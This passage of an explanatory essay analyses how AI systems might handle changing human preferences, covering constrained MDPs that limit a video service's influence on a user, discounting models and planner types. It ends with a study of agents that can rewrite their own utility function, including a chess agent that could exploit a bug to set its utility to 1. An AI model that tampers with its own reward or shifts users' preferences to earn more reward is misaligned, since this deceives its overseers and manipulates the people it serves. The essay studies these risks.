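| Unhappy parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers adoption at both times but ends up with a life worth 12 by their own current values, when they could have had one worth 120. Pettigrew therefore has each self judge by a weighted average, which for each possible life includes only the selves who would exist in it. Suppose the present self has a weight of 3/4. Before the decision, adoption is worth ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99 to the unhappy parent, while remaining child-free is worth 120 because their values would not change, so a nudge towards adoption is not legitimate. For the happy parent, adoption is worth ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38 and remaining child-free is worth 12, so the nudge is legitimate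 if they also approve of it afterwards. They will approve if they then give their present self more weight than their past one.

Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalisation of Pettigrew's rule, but note that Pettigrew uses the averaged values. This difference reverses the verdict in both cases. ParetoUD would select adoption for the unhappy parent, because both selves prefer it, and forbid it for the happy parent, because the earlier self doesn't.

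Fixed weights would not produce Pettigrew's verdict either. In a multi-objective model of the unhappy parent, adoption scores (128, 12) and remaining child-free scores (120, 8). Adoption scores higher on both objectives, so it wins under any positive weights. Pettigrew's average favours remaining child-free only because it leaves out the 8, the score from a parent who would not exist if the agent remained child-free. Which scores count therefore depends on the agent's actions, and Carroll and colleagues say multi-objective models lack this dependence.

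The verdict on the unhappy parent is persuasive, but the one on the happy parent is less so because it lets a government steer someone into parenthood against their present wishes. Pettigrew's paper introduces that nudge as seemingly illegitimate before showing that averaging justifies it. Averaging also requires a common scale. Dividing the happy parent's later values by 32 leaves that self's preferences unchanged, but adoption is then worth only 7 to the earlier self, and averaging no longer justifies the nudge.

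Suppose Bob's case lasts three days and each of his selves rates the whole history. Inaction is worth 30, because only natural Bob exists. If natural Bob gives his own view weight w, constant influence is worth −300w + 300(1 − w), which is less than 30 when w is above 0.45. With fixed weights, the threshold was about 0.65, because influenced Bob's dislike of inaction also counted. At w = 3/4, natural Bob rejects the videos. If he gives equal weight to his selves on each of the three days, influence is worth 100 and he has to approve it.

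Pettigrew gives people much freedom in choosing these weights. They should normally give every self some weight, but they can give none to a self whose values they find morally abhorrent and less to selves they don't identify with. Carroll and colleagues object that if someone revises the weights at each decision, even reasonable weights can lead to inconsistent plans. They also doubt that the weights are separate from the person's present values. Natural Bob's −100 for a video may already reflect how much he cares about the happy conspiracy theorist he could become, in which case the average counts that future self twice.

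Pettigrew considers a nudge legitimate only if the nudger knows the person's weights or has strong evidence of how the person would set them. A video service that learned Bob's weights could also try to change them. If people give more weight to selves they identify with, the service could begin with harmless videos about likeable people who believe conspiracy theories. Once Natural Bob's weight on his own view fell below 0.45, he would pass the test meant to protect him, even though he might still dislike conspiracy theories as much as ever.

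## Can a constraint keep influence within bounds?

A designer who weights Bob's two sets of ratings has to accept whatever amount of influence results from the weights. The designer can instead give the system a single reward to maximise and limit how much it may influence Bob. How well this works depends on whether the limit applies to the average over many possible Bobs or to each of them, and on what the designer counts as not influencing Bob.

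### One reward and a budget

A constrained MDP is an MDP with additional cost functions C₁, …, C_m, each of which assigns a cost to every transition, and a limit d_i for each cost. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take the framework from a 1999 book by Altman. The agent looks for the policy that solves

maximise E[ Σ_t γ^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] subject to E[ Σ_t γ^t C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] ≤ d_i for every i

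Designers often find it easier to state a limit than to build it into the reward. For example, a factory robot should assemble the product quickly without hurting people nearby.

For Bob, suppose the reward is real-time reward summed over three steps without discounting, and each step at which he is a conspiracy theorist has a cost of 1. Doing nothing throughout gives a reward of 30 at a cost of 0. Showing videos throughout gives a reward of 100 at a cost of 2, because Bob is still natural at the first step. If expected total cost can be at most 1, the best fixed sequence of actions is to do nothing. But the system can do better by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose between the two constant policies. Its expected cost is then 1 and its expected reward is 65, the highest possible within the limit.

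The usual way to find such a policy is through its occupancy measure, or how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state. For the coin-tossing policy, the expected numbers of steps are as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows a video |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is natural | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Bob is influenced | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying each entry by Bob's rating gives 15 − 50 + 0 + 100 = 65, and the bottom row adds up to the cost of 1. So reward and cost are both weighted sums of these entries. The entries also have to be consistent with how Bob changes. If x_t(θ, a) is the probability that Bob is at θ and the system takes action a at step t, then

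Σ_a x_{t+1}(influenced, a) = x_t(natural, video) + x_t(influenced, video)

with a similar equation for natural Bob. Since all of these conditions are linear, the problem is a linear programme, which computers can solve efficiently. Dividing each x_t(θ, a) by the total for its θ and t then gives the probability of each action. Here the system shows natural Bob a video with probability 1/2 at the first step, and afterwards does whatever the current Bob prefers.

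Only the first decision is random. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a general version of this for long-run averages. With K constraints, and under a condition on how the states connect, some optimal policy randomises in at most K states.

Replacing the budget with a fixed penalty for each influenced step, known as a Lagrange multiplier, would not make the system prefer the fair coin. At a penalty of 35, constant influence earns 100 − 70 = 30, the same as inaction, so the system has no reason to prefer the fair coin to either constant policy. It would always show videos if the penalty were lower and never show them if it were higher. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each move equally often, every strategy does equally well,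 but only an even mixture is safe if the opponent adapts. The post therefore suggests an algorithm that keeps adjusting the penalty while the policy changes.

For neural networks, Achiam and colleagues limit how much each update can change the policy, and prove a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the budget. They need small updates because they estimate the new policy's costs from data collected under the old one. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) still relies on such estimates. A service that has never shown Bob a video has no data on how one would affect him.

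### Who bears the average?

A service with a million viewers like Bob would convert about half a million of them and leave the rest alone. It would meet its budget of one influenced step per viewer on average, although no viewer would have exactly one.

Over longer horizons, the best policy concentrates the influence on fewer viewers and keeps them converted for as long as possible, because converting Bob loses 110 points at the first step and gains 90 at each step he remains converted. With 100 steps and a budget of 33, the service converts each viewer with probability 1/3 at the first step and keeps those it converts that way until the end.

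The budget gives even less protection if only some people are susceptible. If at most half of the viewers could be converted, the three-step service could convert every susceptible viewer without exceeding an average of one influenced step. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes a similar problem with money. A person has a small chance of winning a lottery and wants to keep the expected proportion of time they spend broke below 30 per cent. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because going broke after such an unlikely win barely raises that proportion.

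Randomising is also hard to justify to the people affected. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that choosing at random what a website's customers see will raise questions about accountability. But it proves that checking whether some policy without randomisation meets the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

The designer could instead require every possible history to stay within the budget. If Bob may never have more than one influenced step, the best policy is to leave him alone and earn 30. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits that the running total of costs must never exceed. An agent that tracks this total has an optimal policy without randomisation, but finding even a good approximation to such a policy is NP-hard in general.

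### Changing the plan halfway

In an ordinary MDP, an optimal policy remains optimal from every state it leads to. This is Bellman's principle, and it means that an agent that solves the problem again partway through has no reason to change its plan. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that the principle can fail when a constraint applies to expected frequencies.

In Haviv's example, as Chong and colleagues present it, the process may spend at most 12.5 per cent of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 1/2 it enters a region where it spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states whatever the agent does. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but leads to bad states 10 per cent of the time. At the start, the agent must plan to choose a, because b would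 bring the average to (20 + 10)/2 = 15 per cent. But if the agent reaches y and applies the same limit from there, it will choose b, because 10 per cent is within the limit.

The coin-tossing plan for Bob has the same problem. Suppose the coin has selected the videos and Bob has just seen the first one. He is now influenced and, under the plan, will remain so for both remaining steps. If the system solves the problem again with a budget of 1, it has to stop the videos immediately. Bob's total is then −100 − 100 + 10 = −190, far worse than if the system had never started them. In the 100-step version, if Bob escaped the first lottery, he would face another the next day if the system planned again with a budget of 33 influenced steps. His chance of escaping ten lotteries in a row would be below 2 per cent.

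Chong and colleagues repair the principle by adjusting the limit as events unfold. In Haviv's example, the limit at y drops to 5 per cent, and a is again the right choice. For Bob, the limit rises to two steps if the coin selects videos and falls to zero if it doesn't. Other work has the agent keep track of a similar changing limit. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) solves Haviv's example with a "risk-to-go", and *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* includes a budget in the state and has the agent choose how much of it to pass on to each possible future.

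This makes the plan consistent, but it's a strange way to treat Bob. The system may keep him converted for two steps only because the coin could have come up the other way. Chong and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing a principle that decisions shouldn't depend on events that can no longer happen. Haviv preferred limits that hold in every history. But no policy can meet such a limit in his own example, because the process may enter the 20 per cent region whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only the consequences of the agent's decisions. The agent would then choose b from either starting point. By the same reasoning, a constraint on the service that influences Bob should not count a conversion that his friends would have brought about anyway.

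### Requiring the same path as under inaction

Carroll and colleagues propose an objective that makes this comparison. It maximises real-time reward, but only among policies that leave the natural reward evolution unchanged:

maximise E[ Σ_t R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ] subject to P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | π) = P(θ₀, …, θ_{H−1} | always do nothing)

Inaction always meets this constraint, so the problem always has a solution. If Bob starts out natural, the system has to keep him natural, and its best option is then to do nothing, which scores 30.

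| Constraint over three steps | Best policy for Bob | Expected real-time reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always show videos | 100 |
| At most one influenced step on average | Toss a coin between the constant policies | 65 |
| At most one influenced step in every history | Always do nothing | 30 |
| Same distribution of θ as under inaction | Always do nothing | 30 |

Carroll and colleagues' constraint is much stronger than a budget on influenced steps. Suppose every viewer, if left alone, would believe in conspiracies for one day. A service that prevented this belief in half of them and prolonged it to two days in the other half would leave the average at one day. A budget of one day would allow this, but their constraint would not, because the sequences of θ would differ from those of viewers left alone. In principle, a constrained MDP can represent their constraint if the state includes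 the history of θ, but it needs limits on the probability of every sequence. With two values of θ and a known starting point, there are four sequences over three steps and 524,288 over twenty.

Even this constraint doesn't protect every individual, because it compares only distributions. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob's friends visit and convert him. A system could talk him out of converting if they came and convert him with videos if they didn't. He would still be converted half the time, as he would if the system did nothing, so the constraint would be met even though the system changed the outcome in both cases.

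The constraint also doesn't limit how the last action influences the person, because it covers θ only up to the start of the last step. In the clickbait example, where users rate clickbait above news until it disillusions them, the system could show news until the last step and then switch to clickbait. The paper's table of optimal policies lists news throughout, which would be correct if the constraint also covered the user's state after the last step.

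With that correction, the constraint excludes a lot of help that people would welcome. Taylor, who can't choose between cooking and teaching, would stay stuck, even though every possible Taylor rates being stuck lowest. Diana's trainer could not nudge her off the couch. If Bob's friends were certain to convert him, the service could not help him resist. In all five examples that the paper tabulates, the policy listed for this objective always takes the default action, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the objective may be too conservative to be practical. Their broad definition of θ makes it more conservative still, because θ includes beliefs. An assistant that told Bob his train was late could break the constraint if the news affected how he rated his options.

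Relaxing the constraint slightly would bring back the lottery. If the system could change the probability of any set of sequences by up to 10 percentage points, it would convert Bob with probability 0.1 and raise its expected reward to 37. A designer could also restrict the kind of influence instead of the amount. Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop in ways that people would endorse on reflection and that are protected against manipulation. They point out that schools and public health campaigns deliberately shape preferences, which many people see as part of their purpose. This approach could allow the trainer's nudges and forbid the conspiracy videos, but someone would have to decide which changes qualify.

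### What counts as doing nothing?

The constraint also requires a definition of inaction. Researchers who study algorithmic amplification, meaning how much a platform's ranking increases the reach of some content, need a similar baseline. Carroll and colleagues report that the most common choice may be a reverse-chronological feed. Other studies have compared a platform with another recommender, random recommendations or no platform, and researchers dispute which comparison is best.

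These baselines can give Bob different natural evolutions. Suppose he follows several accounts that post conspiracy videos every day. Under a chronological feed he would become a conspiracy theorist, so the constraint would require the service to let that happen, and hiding the videos would count as influence. Without the platform he might stay natural. Under random recommendations, his evolution would depend on the catalogue, so people could change how he evolves by uploading more conspiracy videos. A chronological feed may also reflect the platform's past influence, if Bob found those accounts through its recommendations.

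For a chatbot, doing nothing could mean not replying, which is different from never having existed if someone has consulted it every evening for a year. Carroll and colleagues use both ideas. Their formal baseline is a policy that always takes a "no-operation" action, but they describe influence as a departure from what would have happened without the system. In their clickbait example, they treat news as the default because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

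Kanwal and Tran argue that no system that structures people's interactions is neutral, because any design makes some actions easier and others harder. Measuring preferences can change them too. In one experiment they cite, people favoured a medical treatment more when researchers described its results as survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates. So even after choosing a baseline, engineers could affect Bob's θ by asking him about the videos.

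Carroll and colleagues defend the baseline as useful for theoretical analysis, and note that other work on AI safety makes the same assumption. They add that if inaction is especially hard to define in an application, designers should be more cautious about influence there. That is sensible advice for deciding whether to build a system, but it is less helpful to a designer who has to enforce the constraint, because under one plausible baseline the service must leave Bob natural and under another it must let him become a conspiracy theorist.

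## Can hyperbolic discounting explain why people reverse their preferences?

People also change their minds when no system has acted on them. Someone may decide on Monday to go running on Wednesday, then stay in bed when Wednesday comes. Economists often explain such reversals by assuming that the person's tastes stay fixed but rewards count for more when they are close, so the ranking of two options can flip as a date approaches. If every reversal were of this kind, a designer could replace Bob's two reward functions with one reward function and a rule for discounting.

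### Three discount functions

A discount function D(d) is the weight a person gives to a reward that is d days away, with D(0) = 1. Three forms are common:

- exponential: D(d) = γ^d
- hyperbolic: D(d) = 1/(1 + kd)
- quasi-hyperbolic: D(d) = βδ^d for every d of 1 or more

A larger k means steeper discounting. In the quasi-hyperbolic form, δ works like γ, and β is an additional factor between 0 and 1 that multiplies every reward except today's.

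*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the standard example of a reversal. A hyperbolic discounter with a discount rate of k = 1 values $110 tomorrow at 110/2 = 55 today, and so prefers $100 now. If both payments are 30 days further away, the $100 is worth 100/31, or about 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or about 3.44. The person therefore plans to wait for the larger sum, but takes the smaller one when the 30th day comes. The psychiatrist George Ainslie writes that scores of experiments have reported this pattern.

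Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if a reward's weight depends only on its delay and not on the calendar date, only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent. The ratio D(d+1)/D(d) is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps if it arrives one day later. As two neighbouring dates approach, the delay d to the earlier one shrinks to zero. If the ratio depends on d, the person will therefore reverse their preference between some pair of rewards on those dates. Consistency requires the ratio to be the same number γ at every delay, which makes D(d) equal to γ^d. For the hyperbolic function with k = 1, the ratio rises with delay, from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on.

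Diana, whom an AI trainer could nudge off the couch, might be a quasi-hyperbolic discounter with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. A workout gives her a reward of −6 on the day and 8 the day after. The day before, she values it at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 8 = 1 and plans to go. On the day itself, she values it at −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 and stays at home. Her preference reverses even though she has learned nothing new and enjoys fitness as much as she did before.

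### A game between successive selves

Strotz described two ways for someone like Diana to cope. She can bind herself in advance, or she can consider only plans that she will actually carry out. Later researchers developed the second idea into a game in which each day's self is a separate player. An equilibrium policy is one that no self can improve on by changing only its own action, given that all later selves follow the policy. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes*, write this as

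J^{π′ ⊗₁ π}(s) ≤ J^π(s) for every state s and every policy π′

where J is the expected discounted total and π′ ⊗₁ π means following π′ for one step and π from then on.

An equilibrium can be worse for every self than another course of action. Suppose Diana can work out on each of seven days. The last day's self loses 2 by exercising, whatever the earlier selves did, so she doesn't exercise that day. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier day, so she never exercises. But all seven selves would be better off if she exercised every day. The first day's self would get 4 in total, −2 from its own workout and 1 from each of the six that follow. Each later self would get more because it would also receive 8 from the previous day's workout.

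If the days never end, there can be several equilibria. With δ = 0.9, a workout today is worth −2.4 to Diana, and working out on every later day is worth 5.4 in total. She can keep to the rule "exercise as long as I have never missed a day", because by skipping once she would avoid a loss of 2.4 but give up 5.4. Never exercising is still an equilibrium. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, found the same difficulty in a model of economic growth under successive governments. The economy could settle at any capital level in a continuous range, depending on what each government expected its successors to do.

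There may also be no equilibrium without randomness. Suppose Diana, still with β = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, has a one-off chore that gives her a reward of −6 on the day she does it and 16 the day after. Doing it today is worth 1.2 to her, doing it tomorrow is worth 3.78, and never doing it is worth 0. If her policy is to do the chore, she would rather wait until tomorrow, but if her policy is never to do it, she would rather do it today. A policy that depends only on whether the chore is done can therefore be an equilibrium only if she does the chore at random, with a probability of about 4.4 per cent a day. Waiting is then also worth 1.2, and the chore takes her about three weeks on average to get done.

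Bayraktar and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a randomised equilibrium exists for any discount function when there are finitely many states. They add λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward. Each self's best response is then to choose an action with probability proportional to exp(value/λ), and a policy is an equilibrium if applying this formula to its values returns the same policy. Letting λ shrink to zero gives an equilibrium of the original problem.

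Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, extend the result to infinitely many states and to rewards with no upper limit. They also study an algorithm that repeatedly computes the later selves' values under the current policy and replaces the policy with the best responses to those values. If discounting is strong enough, the algorithm converges exponentially fast to the only equilibrium of the entropy-regularised problem. Cao and Wang can then bound how much any self could still gain by deviating in the original problem. A smaller λ reduces the error from the added entropy but weakens the guarantee of convergence. Under weak discounting, the algorithm can fail to converge. Their two-state example has a single equilibrium, but the algorithm ends up alternating between two other policies. Diana's chore shows how this can happen, since the best response to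 "do it" is "wait" and the best response to "never do it" is "do it".

### The date as the reward parameter

A designer can write Diana as a DR-MDP by letting θ be the date of the self who is judging. θ goes up by one at each step, whatever the agent does. The state also has to include the date t, so that each self can tell how far away a transition is. If r is her fixed, undiscounted reward, then

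R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = D(t − θ) · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) for t ≥ θ

Her reward function changes every day, but nobody can influence it. Every policy produces the same sequence of θ as inaction does, so no objective can create an influence incentive. The constraint that θ must develop as it would under inaction, which kept Taylor stuck between two careers, rules out no policies here. Real-time reward also loses its usual danger. Each self gives its own day a weight of 1, so the objective becomes the unweighted sum of r. A workout is then worth 8 − 6 = 2, and the trainer will encourage it.

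A discount function applies only to the present and future, so the formula leaves out the steps before θ. Cao and Wang, for example, define rewards only from the judging self's date onwards. In a DR-MDP each self rates every step, including past ones, so the designer has to decide how much the past steps count.

| Who rates Diana's workout | Weight on the cost of 6 | Weight on the benefit of 8 | Total |
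|---|---|---|---|
| Diana the day before | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Diana on the day | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Diana the day after, ignoring the past | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Diana the day after, counting the past in full | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If the past has no weight, the last self will approve of any sacrifice that earlier selves made for it. Diana would still value the workout at 8 the day after if its immediate reward had been −600 instead of −6. Even a consistent person is then normatively ambiguous. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.7 values the workout at −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 on the day and skips it, but the next day's self ignores the −6 and wishes the workout had happened. The conflict disappears if the designer extends the exponential formula backwards, so that yesterday has a weight of 1/0.7. Each self's reward function is then a multiple of every other's, so they all rank policies the same way. But this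 makes the past count for more than the present, and few people would say they feel that way about last year's workouts.

Bob doesn't fit this model. His ratings on any given date depend on whether he has seen the videos, so the date alone can't determine them. Discounting also can't turn −100 into 100, because it only multiplies rewards by positive weights. To explain Bob by discounting, a designer would have to split each video's effect over several days, such as a thrill now and regret later. But then a Bob who had never seen a video would also want one when the time came to watch it. The designer could check this by asking viewers who hadn't been shown the videos.

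### Combining objectives with different discount rates

A person can look like a hyperbolic discounter even if each of their motives is time-consistent. Suppose someone averages a patient view, with weights 0.9^t, and an impatient one, with weights 0.5^t. The combined weights are 1, 0.70, 0.53 and 0.427, so the step-to-step discount factors are 0.70, 0.76 and 0.81. These factors rise towards 0.9 because the impatient weights shrink faster, so the patient weights make up more and more of the average. In Ekeland and Lazrak's model, a government that adds up the lifetime utilities of living and future generations also discounts with a mixture of two exponentials, and its plans are time-inconsistent.

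Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that the problem is general. The proof requires the combined preferences to satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and to be indifferent between two prospects whenever every separate objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ (plus a constant), with the same weights in every state. Pitis also requires today's preferences about tomorrow's choice to match tomorrow's own. Over one step, each objective discounts its future by its own factor γ_i, while the combination uses a single factor γ. The weights can stay the same only if

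w₁γ₁ = w₁γ and w₂γ₂ = w₂γ

and, if neither weight is zero, this means that γ₁ = γ₂. Objectives with different discount factors therefore have no consistent combination of this kind.

Pitis illustrates this with a procrastinator. Each day of work earns a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, and each day of play earns a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5.

| Plan | Value at the start |
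|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play exactly once. But the next day the procrastinator faces the same table and plays again, and so follows the worst of the four plans.

The remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its own discount factor every day. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Another day of play followed by work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, while starting work at once is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the procrastinator works. The combined reward is now non-Markovian, because the value of playing today depends on how long ago the plan began as well as on the current state and action. Adding one number per objective to the state makes the reward Markovian again.

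This makes the first day's preferences determine all later choices, which is the initial reward objective in another form. Pitis objects that people shouldn't be stuck with the preferences of their ancestors, and proposes a compromise called historical discounting. Each day's weights combine a share η carried over from the past with a share 1 − η from present preferences. In one example, the procrastinator comes to value occasional play over the first ten days. With η = 1, the best plan is still to play once and then work forever, which is worth 3.200 to the first self. With η = 0.9, the best plan is to play once, work for 14 days and then play every tenth day. This plan gives the later selves what they want and is still worth 3.105 to the first.

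That works well when preferences change on a fixed schedule, as in the example. If a video service had caused the change, the same formula would gradually give influenced Bob control.

### The privileged reward objective

If the changes in someone's choices are due to a bias, a designer may want to ignore them and serve the stable preferences underneath. Carroll and colleagues call this the privileged reward objective. It picks one reward parameter θ* and uses it to rate every step:

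maximise E[ Σ_t R_{θ*}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

For Diana, θ* could be a self without the factor β, who values the workout at 2. For Bob, it could be natural Bob. The system would then leave him alone even if he started out influenced, so this choice avoids the lock-in that initial reward can cause. Carroll and colleagues also include in this category Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, although nobody can reach that state of mind.

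Evans and colleagues try to infer θ* from behaviour. They model a person who chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(α · EU(a)), where α measures how reliably the person picks the better option. EU(a) is the expected utility of the action and what follows it, with each later reward discounted by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). They start with a range of possible utilities, beliefs, discount rates and values of α, and consider both people who foresee their own reversals and people who don't. They then use Bayes' rule to work out which combinations best explain the observed actions.

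In an example from Evans and colleagues, someone sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Steep discounting explains this if the café looked better from a distance and the doughnuts looked better from the doorway. A simple preference for doughnuts doesn't, because another doughnut shop was closer to the start, and a simple preference for the café doesn't explain why the person stopped. In another test, the person chooses doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model without time inconsistency infers that the person prefers doughnuts, but Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café.

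That is only slightly better than a coin toss, though the figure rises if the program assumes that people rarely act at random. Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain similar routes, and the explanations they rated highest involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The model's inferences are therefore much like those people make about one another, but the study doesn't show that either are right, since the walkers were fictional and had no preferences to check against.

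The same actions can have different explanations. Someone who takes a longer route may be avoiding doughnuts, or may be heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it is closed. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that if nobody knows how a person departs from rationality, observing their behaviour can't determine what they want. Evans and colleagues can infer preferences because they assume a particular form of bias.

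The designer must also decide that the bias is an error, which isn't obvious. Galperti and Strulovici (2013) argue in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency* that someone who truly looks ahead must care about their overall well-being in all future periods, which necessarily makes them time-inconsistent. Suppose Diana's well-being today is today's pleasure plus half of tomorrow's well-being, a quarter of the next day's, an eighth of the day after that's, and so on. Tomorrow's pleasure then has a weight of 1/2. So does the next day's, because 1/4 comes directly and 1/4 comes through tomorrow's well-being. Every later day's pleasure also gets 1/2, which is the discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 that makes her skip the workout. A designer who removed β as a mistake would overrule how she cares about her future.

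Choosing a privileged self doesn't prevent influence either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, a would-be poet. If θ* is his ambitious self, the best policy is still to push him into a life he will dislike.

### Reversals that discounting leaves out

Discounting explains many choices about money well, but it explains human choices in general less well. *Time discounting and time preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reviewed three decades of research and reported "spectacular variation" in the discount rates that different studies implied. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites the review's verdict that the standard discounted-utility model "has little empirical support". Hyperbolic discounting fixes only one of that model's failures. In 1992, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec described several patterns that no function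 of delay alone can fit. For example, people discount small sums more steeply than large ones, and gains more steeply than losses.

Frederick and colleagues stress that time preference is only one of many things that affect choices between now and later. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may do so because they doubt that the $110 will arrive. Carroll and colleagues cite later work by Loewenstein and others that lists several causes of real preference change, including habit, satiation, conditioning, social influence and ageing. A video service can't affect how its viewers age, but it can shape their habits and introduce them to new friends.

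Even if all of a person's preference reversals came from discounting, they could still be open to influence, because their discount rate, k, can change. Hunger may make someone more impatient, so a food-delivery app that sends pictures of burgers just before lunch could raise a customer's k for long enough to get an order. In a DR-MDP of that customer, θ would have to include k as well as the date, and the app's actions could then change k.

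## How should an agent plan when its actions will change the reward it plans by?

A customer who knows that pictures of burgers make them impatient can prevent the impatience by keeping the delivery app closed until after lunch. A planner can't avoid a change that depends only on the date, since Wednesday comes whatever Diana does on Monday. But when a preference changes only because of something the planner does, the planner can decide whether to do it, and the right decision depends on what they expect to want afterwards.

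### The potential addict

In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond discussed a potential addict who is curious about a drug and wants to try it. The following illustrative numbers represent how much this person values each possible outcome.

| | Value to the first self | Value to the self after one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Try once and stop | 3 | 1 |
| Never try | 2 | (this self never exists) |
| Try and continue | 0 | 5 |

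A committed planner chooses a whole plan at the start and can stick to it. It tries the drug once and stops, which the first self values at 3. A naive planner chooses the same plan but can't stick to it and doesn't foresee that its values will change. After trying the drug, it chooses again by its new values and continues, which the first self values at 0. A sophisticated planner can't bind its later self either, but it predicts what that self will do. Because trying the drug would lead to addiction, it never tries it, which the first self values at 2.

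Let V₁(a, b) be the first self's value for action a followed by action b, and let b*(a) be the action the later self will choose after a.

- The committed planner maximises V₁(a, b) over both a and b.
- The sophisticated planner maximises V₁(a, b*(a)) over a alone.
- The naive planner takes the first action of the committed plan, then does b*(a).

The committed and sophisticated planners use Strotz's two remedies for inconsistent discounting. Pollak corrected Strotz's analysis in 1968. Ekeland and Lazrak's successive governments are sophisticated planners, because each knows that it will disagree with its successors and can't bind them. The naive planner has what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice seems well suited to the person's concerns but the series of choices doesn't suit them.

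Being able to commit is worth 1 point to the first self, the difference between 3 and 2. People do look for ways to commit, such as the Christmas savings plans that banks offer to customers who are poor at saving (Schelling, 1980). Few such arrangements are perfectly reliable. If a clinic could make the person stop with probability p, trying the drug would be worth 3p, which is better than the 2 from abstaining only if p is above 2/3. The same calculation applies to someone who isn't sure that the drug would hook them. A person who thinks the risk is 10 per cent will expect 2.7 from trying it. If the risk is really 60 per cent, the expected value is only 1.2, and they should have abstained.

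Tastes can also change without causing this trouble. If stopping were worth 6 to the later self instead of 1, all three planners would try once and stop. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives sufficient conditions for naive and sophisticated plans to agree when a person consumes a single good over time, and for an unchanging utility function to represent the shared plan. For such a person, Stigler and Becker's assumption of stable tastes would be harmless. Selden and Wei add that this consistency helps to protect people from Dutch books, sets of trades that look acceptable individually but together guarantee a loss.

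Other people can cause or prevent the conflict for the potential addict. A dealer who slips the sophisticated planner a free sample moves them from 2 to 0, and one sample is enough because the later self will want to continue. A treatment that kept the new taste from forming would let the person try the drug and stop without needing commitment. The discounting model of Diana's missed workouts has no counterpart to either intervention.

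### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A program that can edit its own code could face the addict's choice about its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, each action both makes a move in the outside world and chooses the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. A utility function u gives each history a score between 0 and 1. The paper compares three ways of planning.

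- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility functions it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function, and assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions.
- A realistic agent also judges by its present function, but predicts that any new function it adopts will guide its later actions.

At step t, the ignorant and realistic agents both maximise the expected value of Σ γ^{k−t} u_t(h_k), where h_k is the history up to and including step k. They differ only in how they predict h_k. The hedonistic agent uses u_{k+1} instead of u_t. In DR-MDP terms, it evaluates each step with the reward function of the self present at the end of that step.

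In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. Suppose three games remain and a win is worth 1. The agent wins 60 per cent of games when it tries and 10 per cent when it has no reason to try. It can enter the command during the first game without affecting how it plays that game. Without discounting, the agents predict these totals.

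| | Enters the command | Doesn't enter it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic agent | 3 | 1.8 |
| Ignorant agent | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Realistic agent | 0.8 | 1.8 |

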